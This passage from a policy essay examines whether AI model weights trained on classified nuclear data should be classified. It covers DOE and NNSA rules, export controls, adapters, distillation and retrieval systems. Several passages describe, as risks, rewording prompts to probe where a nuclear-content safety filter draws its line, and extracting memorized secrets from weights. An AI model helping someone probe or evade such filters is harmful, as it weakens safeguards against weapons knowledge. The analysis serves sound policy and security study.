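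It is unclear how far this has progressed. In December 2025, NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas about developing AI on classified systems. Its request, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (NNSA, 2025), covered training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), ways to anonymize sensitive data, and combinations of general-purpose models with specialized ones that use NNSA's data. This suggests that the agency had not yet settled these matters. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It is the first cloud authorized across the whole weapons complex, and it will host NNSA's first Genesis work. The announcement lists simulation and data analysis among the system's uses but doesn't mention training a model on Restricted Data.

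The Pentagon's plan is more explicit about training. According to The Decoder, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would bring a copy of a model into an accredited data centre and train it on classified military data, such as surveillance reports. Company staff would need clearances to see the data, which the Pentagon would still own. Officials intended to test the idea on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that the trained models would be separate versions for military use.

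If the versions are kept separate, the company's commercial model never learns from the classified data. But ownership of the data doesn't settle who controls the military version's weights. They would combine the company's most valuable asset with the government's secrets, and either side could object to the other keeping a copy. If the company later used the military version to help train a commercial one, for example by having it write practice answers, some of the secrets might pass into a model the public can use.

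### A filter built from an official list

In Anthropic's work with NNSA, information went the other way. Together with the national laboratories, they built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and troubling ones. (In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns things to categories, unlike the derivative classifiers who review documents.) The developers used NNSA's list of risk indicators and tested the classifier on 300 artificial prompts, so they didn't need real customers' conversations. CDO Magazine gives its accuracy as 96%, which would mean about 12 errors if the figure refers to those 300 prompts.

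Anthropic runs the filter in Claude, so anyone can probe a program based on government expertise. A user could reword a question until the filter stopped flagging it and learn something about where the boundary lies. The "No Comment" policy for cleared staff guards against the same kind of leak. The risk depends on what the filter detects. If it detects signs that somebody wants to build a weapon, it reveals little that isn't obvious. If it detected the correct value of a secret number, a user could find that number by testing guesses.

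### Guidance on the classification of models

No public Department of Energy rule establishes that a model takes the classification of its training data, though one of the unpublished classification guides may settle the question. The closest published text is the department's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy it approved that December and amended a month later.

Under the policy, staff must follow the markings and security controls on any data they use to train a model, prompt it or produce something with it. Access to a model and its training must match the sensitivity of the data. Anyone unsure whether information is classified must consult a derivative classifier or another classification official before entering it. If controlled data unexpectedly appear in an answer, staff follow the same procedure as for any other spill.

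The access rule has nearly the same practical effect as inherited classification. If a laboratory trained a model on Secret documents, it would have to limit the model to people who may see such documents. But the weights wouldn't themselves be Secret, so an official could in principle decide later that they reveal nothing and release them. A strict inheritance rule would keep the weights classified whatever they revealed.

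The policy also leaves out much of the work where a model's classification matters most. It excludes generative AI that forms part of a national security system, a category that broadly covers military, intelligence and classified computer systems and so probably includes Venado. It also doesn't apply to generative AI used in basic or applied research. Contractors, who run the weapons laboratories, remain largely under older rules.

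In those cases reviewers presumably fall back on Part 1045 and ask whether the weights contain or reveal classified information. Private companies with a Department of Energy permit to use Restricted Data must also follow *10 C.F.R. § 1016.19*. If a company is "not positive" that information it produces falls outside the definition of Restricted Data, and the department's guide doesn't settle the matter, it must mark the information Confidential Restricted Data and ask whether it is classified. An AI company that trained a model on Restricted Data could hardly be positive about the weights, because no test can rule out every secret, so it would have to mark them. A weapons laboratory with the same doubt would have to protect them at the higher Secret level.

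### The export rule on weights

The United States once wrote an export rule specifically for model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which dealt mostly with exports of AI chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

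A common estimate of training operations is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. (Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the program works out the adjustments.) For the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example, C is about 7 × 10²³, less than 1% of the threshold. A hundred passes through the specialist corpus of 100 million tokens would add only 5 × 10²⁰, or five millionths of the threshold.

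So the rule would have missed a small model full of secrets. It was meant to control general capability, for which computing power is a rough proxy, and other laws already covered classified information. Chandler's largest version would also have fallen well below the threshold. By the same estimate, training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6% of the threshold amount of computing.

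The rule exempted published weights, which anyone could already download, and closed models less powerful than the best published one. The 1997 classification review treated published science the same way. But the exemption also let a company avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights for everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to keep them from.

The rule mostly did not cover architecture or training data. A foreign company with only a description of a network's layers would still have to collect trillions of tokens and pay for months of computing, whereas one with the weights could use the model almost at once.

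On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly countries. No replacement specific to weights seems to have followed. General export law still applies. It mostly exempts published technology, but exporters need a licence if they know an item will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Restricted Data law applies whether or not a file leaves the country.

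By July 2026 the Trump administration had turned to dictating which companies could have access to the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). This control can work while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

### What companies publish

For most models, the developer decides which parts to release. Current practice falls roughly into three groups.

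| Type | Example | Architecture | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | OpenAI's o3 | Mostly undisclosed | Described only in general terms | The company keeps them, and customers use the model remotely |
| Open-weight | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Published in detail | Described in outline but not released | Anyone who accepts the licence can download them |
| Fully open | OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI | Published, with the code | Published | Published |

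Some models are neither fully open nor fully closed. Los Alamos has a copy of o3's weights, but the model is closed to everyone else. Nvidia has released much, but not all, of the training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, which the weapons laboratories added to their project.

Open-weight companies publish the weights, which the export rule was written to protect, and withhold the training data, which the rule did not cover. They withhold the data for commercial reasons, since a carefully chosen dataset helps competitors and a public list of its contents can help authors sue for copyright infringement. But publishing the weights may also release some of the data: researchers extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Llama. Outsiders can test for this more reliably if the data are public too, because they then know which passages the model was trained on. A developer who discovers a problem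 after release can't recall downloaded copies.

The Department of Energy now plans to build scientific models whose weights anyone can download, under its Genesis Open Model Initiative, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. The proposed subjects include biology, materials and fusion research. The department kept some fusion results from LASNEX classified until 2018.

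## Where the line could fall among architecture, training data and weights

If the Department of Energy trains a model on Restricted Data, somebody will have to decide what to mark as classified. The decision is easy for the training documents, because using a secret report to train a model doesn't declassify it. It is probably easy for the architecture too. The weights are much harder, and there are at least four ways to treat them.

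### Whether an architecture is like a solver

The architecture is only partly comparable to the solver. Both do the calculating, but the solver in the engineer's cooling program contains Newton's law of cooling, whereas the layout of her neural network contains nothing about heat. She would still have a cooling program if she replaced the properties of steel in the solver with those of copper, but she might not if she replaced the network's weights.

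An architecture is more like a formula with unset coefficients, such as y = a + bx + cx², than a solver, because anyone can fit it to any data. The physics that a programmer would write into a solver ends up in the network's weights, mixed with the properties of materials such as steel and any quirks of the training examples. The weights can therefore serve as a solver, a data library and a set of fitted constants at once.

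Specialized networks are a partial exception. The engineer's network has no input for the depth of the water, which suggests that depth makes little difference. Stephen Younger testified in the Lee case that much of a weapons code's value lay in knowing what to leave out, and a network's list of inputs can reveal some of that knowledge. A reviewer would therefore have to examine a network built for a weapons problem much as she would a solver. A general language model's inputs and outputs are just tokens, so its architecture reveals no such knowledge.

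American constitutional law may favour a similar line. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. They also think classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which courts rarely allow. Their argument matters mainly for private developers, because the government has more power over what its own laboratories publish.

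### Inheritance: weights as a data library

Everforth ECS, a government contractor, holds the simplest view of weights, that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". Spelled out, the argument might run like this:

1. A secret table stays secret when somebody converts it to another file format.
2. Training converts the information in the data into weights.
3. The weights therefore take the highest level and category found in the training data.

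This describes some networks well, such as those that replace equation-of-state tables, because a user can print a close copy of the original table from them. The definition of a source document in the Code of Federal Regulations also allows for information surviving a change of form, since it covers classified information that somebody has paraphrased, restated or "generated in new form" in something new.

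The comparison with a file format is weak because a conversion keeps the whole table, while training may keep almost nothing of a passage that the model sees once. If one Secret page slipped into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a rule that models inherit the classification of their training data would make the entire model Secret, even if it had retained nothing from that page. By the same logic, everything a physicist wrote after reading a Secret report would be Secret, even if it had nothing to do with the report.

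A defender of inheritance can reply that a reviewer cannot read weights the way she can read a shopping list, so she should assume they contain classified information. This is a good reply, but it turns inheritance from a claim about what the weights contain into a rule for handling material that nobody has reviewed, like the PARD rule at Los Alamos.

Such a rule could be hard to lift. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a derivative classifier may use a source document to classify something or raise its classification level, but never to lower it. To declassify the weights, an authorized official would have to determine that they no longer contain or reveal anything classified. Nobody can establish that with certainty, so a rule meant as a temporary precaution might remain in force for as long as the model exists.

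### The disclosure test: weights as fitted constants

A constant fitted to one nuclear test can reveal that test's result, but if it is fitted to a thousand tests, it reveals very little about any of them. Model weights are also fitted numbers, and Part 1045 classifies matter by what it contains or reveals. On this view, two models trained on the same secret files can be classified differently if only one of them can reveal the secrets.

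Zhang and Henderson come close to this position in *AI “Born Secret”?*. They suggest that a model's weights might be secret from birth if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve, and that perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be secret. They also suggest that if a developer could stop a model from communicating secrets, only its outputs might be classified. That would favour closed models, whose developers can filter the answers, over open-weight ones. But classifying only the outputs is hard to reconcile with the regulation, because restricting access to information doesn't declassify it.

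The serious difficulty is showing that a model does not reveal something. Suppose it gives away a secret in one of every 5,000 answers. If a reviewer asks 10,000 random questions, the probability that she never sees the secret is

(1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.14

An adversary with the weights could ask the model millions of targeted questions. Even a small model could hold a secret, because a three-digit number takes only about ten bits to record, and the small models in the memorization experiments stored that much in three weights. The reviewer also needs to know the secret to recognize it in an answer. Her list of test questions might be more sensitive than most of the training documents, because it would bring together the facts the laboratory most wants to protect.

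But reviewers aren't certain about paper documents either. A report may contain a hint that only a foreign specialist would notice, and a derivative classifier still has to decide. The disclosure test requires the same kind of judgment about weights, but the published rules contain no agreed standard for how much testing is enough.

Testing a model for memorized sentences would certainly not be enough, because a model that understood a secret design could explain it without repeating any of them. Sandia Lab News reports that researchers on Chandler, the laboratories' shared model, want it not to memorize the data "but still understand it". That is a sensible aim for proprietary reports, but it might be the worst outcome for a secret design.

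### Compilation: weights made from public sources

Researchers working with the US Army trained a language model, TRACLM, only on unclassified and publicly released text. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) rates the model as very unlikely to produce output more highly classified than its training data, but warns that classification by compilation is a risk with all large language models.

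A training corpus is a very large collection of documents, and training arranges their contents so that a user can get an answer without finding or reading them. Under the compilation rule, officials could classify the weights even if every source were public.

Zhang and Henderson draw on a 1979 court case, *United States v. Progressive*. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees and used what he learned in an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* magazine. The government argued that although the information was in the public domain, the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge temporarily blocked its publication. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a model's synthesis of public sources in the same way.

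The case is a better precedent for association than for compilation, because the government objected to a few ideas joined in a specific way, not to the size of a collection. It is also a weak precedent, because the government dropped the case later in 1979, after similar information had appeared elsewhere and before any appeals court ruled on the injunction.

Quist's objection to classifying public collections applies here too, since an adversary can download the same documents and train their own model. Nobody could say which document made the corpus complete enough to classify, and an index of the web would raise the same problem. Training is expensive, so the weights save an adversary far more than clerical work, but most of that expense goes on computing and engineering that any general model needs and has little to do with weapons.

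The compilation argument is more convincing when experts choose the data. Suppose designers at a weapons laboratory trust only twelve of a thousand public tables, and the laboratory trains a model on those twelve, repeating each a hundred times. Which tables they chose is secret. Membership tests were nearly perfect for texts that a model had seen 64 times, so an outsider with the weights could test all thousand tables and probably identify the twelve. The weights would then reveal the designers' choice, so the disclosure test would cover this case too.

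### Separation: secrets in prompts and documents

A laboratory can avoid much of this trouble by never training a model on secrets. It can keep them in prompts and documents, as weapon designers keep dimensions in an input deck, and use an unclassified model to work on them. One way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt.

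Companies already sell such systems to the government. Fortune (2026) describes products that keep sensitive documents in walled-off libraries, separate from what the commercial model learned in training. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, describes specialized models that must find and cite the relevant classified documents rather than answer from memory. Such instructions can reduce a model's reliance on its training, but they don't remove anything from the weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory's classified network has a chat tool called Terrier that helps weapons researchers find documents in an archive of millions.

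Keeping documents in a separate library also fits the access rules better than training a model on them. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order on nuclear weapon data requires networks to limit access to people who need to know the specific information they are opening. A retrieval program can check a user's permissions before it puts a document in the prompt. If a model had learned from every document, there would be no separate item to check. A laboratory can also delete a document from a library in seconds, whereas methods for removing its contents from a trained model often fail.

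However, some knowledge is hard to supply in a prompt. Sandia's first set of laboratory data for Chandler would fill a one-million-token prompt 150 times. Search can find the right page for a specific question but is a poor way to learn a pattern spread across ten thousand simulations. Carlson adds that retrieval is of limited use for datasets the laboratories can't easily share.

A supporter of separation could answer that a laboratory should train a removable add-on on classified data and leave the base model unchanged. That keeps classified information out of the base model, but it gives up the idea that secrets belong only in prompts and documents.

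The arrangement also depends on what happens to the prompts afterwards. Fortune warns that a document uploaded to an ordinary commercial model may end up in future training data, or in a temporary store that the provider can see. If a laboratory saved a year of classified conversations and trained its next model on them, the new model's weights would contain the secrets.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each position to the weights in four situations. The verdicts are inferences from the arguments above, not official rulings.

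| Case | Inheritance | Disclosure test | Compilation | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unclassified model reads classified files | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified, unless the original corpus was a classified compilation | Unclassified, as intended |
| An adapter trained on classified data is stored beside a public base model | Adapter classified, base unclassified | Adapter classified if it reveals a secret, base unclassified | Adapter classified if its data are, or if the selection adds enough | Base unclassified, but the adapter breaks the rule against training on secrets |
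| A model trained on public data infers a classified fact | Unclassified | Classified if the weights supply the fact | May be classified | Base no longer safely unclassified |
| A student model learns from a classified model's outputs | Depends on whether the outputs or the teacher count as the source | Classified if the student reveals a secret | May be classified, even if each output is harmless | Unclassified only if the outputs carry no secrets |

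The positions agree that reading classified files doesn't make a model classified, because reading doesn't change its weights. However, many systems store a model's intermediate calculations on a long document so that it needn't process the text again for the next question. The model can use this stored file to answer questions about the document, so the file should have the same protection as the document. A technician might mistake the file for part of the model, because it is a long list of numbers.

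A conversation can also become more sensitive than any single prompt in it. The Department of Energy's policy on generative AI tells staff to check whether their prompts comply with a tool's data restrictions both individually and "aggregated", although the policy doesn't cover national security systems. Sinkula similarly warns that an email recipient can create a classified association by adding a comment to an innocent message, and a chat log is a long series of such additions.

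### An adapter beside a public model

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what a model does. In low-rank adaptation, the most common method, the developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables of numbers, B and A. For one layer with original weights W, the adapted weights are

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many.

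The adapter for this one layer still has plenty of room for secrets. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 79,000 tokens of text that carry 3 bits each, roughly a short novel. The 3.6-bit figure comes from fully trained models, so this is only a rough guide. In *Leaking LoRa*, Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025) trained an adapter on customer support messages that contained passwords from a well-known leaked list. They recovered 37 of the first 200, though the early entries on that list are very common passwords, so the base model might have guessed some of them anyway. They traced most of the password information to a few layers, and after they edited the model they could recover none. This gives some support to Zhang and Henderson's idea that only certain weights might be secret, though failing to recover a password doesn't prove that it is gone.

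The base model stays unclassified as long as nobody changes its file. If a technician adds the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, W, and saves the result as one model, the new file needs the same protection as the adapter, because anyone who has it can download W and subtract it to recover BA. Keeping the adapter separate has a precedent in paper documents, where an author can put secret material in a classified addendum and keep the main text unclassified.

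Adapters can also divide secrets by who may see them. *SecureLLM* (2024) proposes a separate adapter for each store of information, and the system attaches only those the user is permitted to use. A laboratory with ten stores would need ten adapters, rather than 1,023 models to cover every combination of permissions. Association remains a problem, because a user with two adapters might get a classified statement from facts that are harmless separately. Someone would have to review the combinations as well as the individual adapters.

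Training a separate model for each access level can also make the models much less useful, because each has less data to learn from, according to experiments in *DOMBA* (2024). The paper instead proposes splitting the documents between two models and combining their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower value, such as the harmonic mean. If one model was trained on a secret word and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the other gives it 0.001, the harmonic mean is about 0.002, so the word will rarely appear. An ordinary word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.55. The method fails if both models were trained on the secret, so documents that share one have to go to the same model. It also protects only the combined predictions, so a thief who took both sets of weights could query each model separately.

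### A fact that nobody put in the data

The rule that weights inherit the classification of their training data works worst for a model that infers a secret. Because all the training data are public, the weights are unclassified under this rule, yet a user may be able to get classified information from them. Zhang and Henderson recall that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976, and they say the government classified his work. If a model produced a similar design, its developer could hardly defend it by pointing out that the training data were unclassified.

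Under the disclosure test, it matters where the inference takes place. In the earlier example, a reader could work out a town's position from its distances to three others. If a user types in the distances and the model calculates the position, the weights have supplied only geometry. Someone could also use a pocket calculator to work out a secret, but that doesn't make the calculator classified. If the model learned the distances in training and gives the position to anyone who asks, the weights reveal it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was trained on answers that always suited a user of one sex but never stated which, so it had to infer the user's sex from the pattern.

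Many real cases will fall between these, with a model recalling some facts, finding others on the web and reasoning about both. It would be odd to classify a model's weights whenever it arrived at a secret this way, because almost any capable model might then qualify.

A post on a Canisius University blog would nevertheless classify a model on the basis of a single answer. In its example, a Secret-level model sends its answers to a Top Secret model for checking. If the checker recognizes Top Secret information, the lower model immediately becomes Top Secret and has to go offline. But one correct answer may be luck. A model that guesses a three-digit number a thousand times will get it right about once, even if its weights contain nothing about the number. The checker could also leak information, because blocking an answer would confirm that it was close to a secret.

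The government has the same difficulty with a private company's model. If the Secretary of Energy classified information that the company had generated, the Code of Federal Regulations would require a notice in the Federal Register, though it needn't give any details. But if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, they might infer from even a vague notice that the model was worth querying.

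### A student of a classified model

Developers often train a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, a method called distillation. Suppose the teacher is a classified program, Y = 1.3f, whose constant came from two secret tests. The laboratory releases only the program's answers for two harmless objects: 1.3 for f = 1 and 13 for f = 10. A student program fitted to these answers has a constant of exactly 1.3.

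A reviewer of either answer would see a number about a harmless object, but the student now has the teacher's whole calibration, including whatever can be inferred from the constant about the two secret tests.

Language models can also pick up information from indirect examples. In another experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training text. The model learned the word well enough to describe it on request, although a filter that searched the examples for the word would have found nothing.

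It is unclear whether a student model trained on a classified teacher model's outputs should inherit the teacher's classification. If classification follows the training data and reviewers have cleared every output, the student is unclassified. A stricter rule would classify all the teacher's students, then their students. If some of the outputs reached the web, this rule could eventually cover models whose developers had never heard of the original teacher.

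The disclosure test avoids that result, because a student model that learned only spelling corrections from a classified model probably contains no secrets. A reviewer still needs to know that the student had a teacher so she can tell what to look for. The Department of Energy's generative AI policy makes users responsible for documenting where their data came from and how they transformed it, especially when AI generates synthetic data. This record would help the reviewer even for systems the policy doesn't cover.

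### The Keystone Principle and a divided model

If a complete system can output a secret, the Keystone Principle implies that the architecture, the weights, any adapter, the retrieved documents and the information about how they fit together cannot all be public. Protecting only the architecture would achieve little, because a weights file usually lists the size of every layer, and a specialist could reconstruct much of the design from it.

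When a public base model has an adapter trained on secrets, the adapter is the natural piece to protect. But weights can also be split in a way that makes it harder to decide which piece to protect. Suppose a secret weight is 1.3. A technician picks a random number, say 7.2, saves it in one file, and saves 1.3 − 7.2 = −5.9 in another. If he does this for every weight, with fresh random numbers from a wide enough range, neither file reveals anything useful alone, but anyone with both can add them together to recover the model.

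The disclosure test has to consider what a file reveals together with everything else that is public. A reviewer who applied the test to one file at a time would clear two files that are revealing only in combination. The Keystone Principle prevents this by requiring the laboratory to protect one of them, and the laboratory can choose which. Similarly, an encrypted message can travel over an open network while the key stays secret.

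Classifying one part isn't always enough, as the invented solver y = s × p showed. If a laboratory classified its training documents but published the weights, readers could use the weights to extract any documents the model had memorized.

### The costs of classifying too much or too little

Overclassification is an error under the rules. Sinkula tells reviewers that marking a document Secret when it should be Confidential counts as misclassification. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

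One document can determine who may use a shared model. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, people with its lower clearance, called L, may see Confidential Restricted Data but not Secret Restricted Data. If a laboratory trained a model on a thousand Confidential reports and one Secret report, and the model inherited the highest classification in its training data, nobody with only an L clearance could use it.

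The laboratories might also disagree about how to classify the documents. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* reports that members of a panel said the national laboratories lack a common understanding of which classification levels apply to which kinds of information. The panel also said it was an open question who owns a model trained on several laboratories' classified data. If the model inherited the classification of its training data, the other laboratories would have to follow the strictest laboratory's marking.

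Delay matters more for a model than for a report. The department must review its classification guides at least every five years. A report on plutonium chemistry may still be useful after such a wait, but a five-year-old language model is mostly of historical interest, so waiting for the next review is close to deciding never to release the weights.

Classifying too little can do permanent damage. Zhang and Henderson point out that nobody can take back an open model that contains Restricted Data. Its release wouldn't automatically declassify the information, so people without clearances could discuss the model's answers freely while cleared experts could not. They also ask whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at a later step toward a weapon. Controls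 on plutonium and enriched uranium, for example, work the same way whatever a model reveals.

Unreleased weights and training data can still be stolen. CSIS describes them as high-value targets and notes that the unclassified research systems around the weapons laboratories are not completely sealed. Carlson puts the 70-billion-weight version of Llama at about 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could question a stolen model for years without leaving a record on the laboratory's computers.

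The consequences of the rule depend heavily on where the weights are going. On a classified network whose users all have the necessary clearances and need to know, a Secret label on an adapter makes little practical difference, so a laboratory can presume that the adapter is as secret as its data. The choice of rule matters more when the weights will leave that network, perhaps for another laboratory or for the company that supplied the base model. The case for presuming secrecy is strongest for a public release, because a mistaken release can't be undone. But the presumption needs some way to end, such as an agreed set of tests, or it will have the same effect as a rule that weights inherit the classification of their data.
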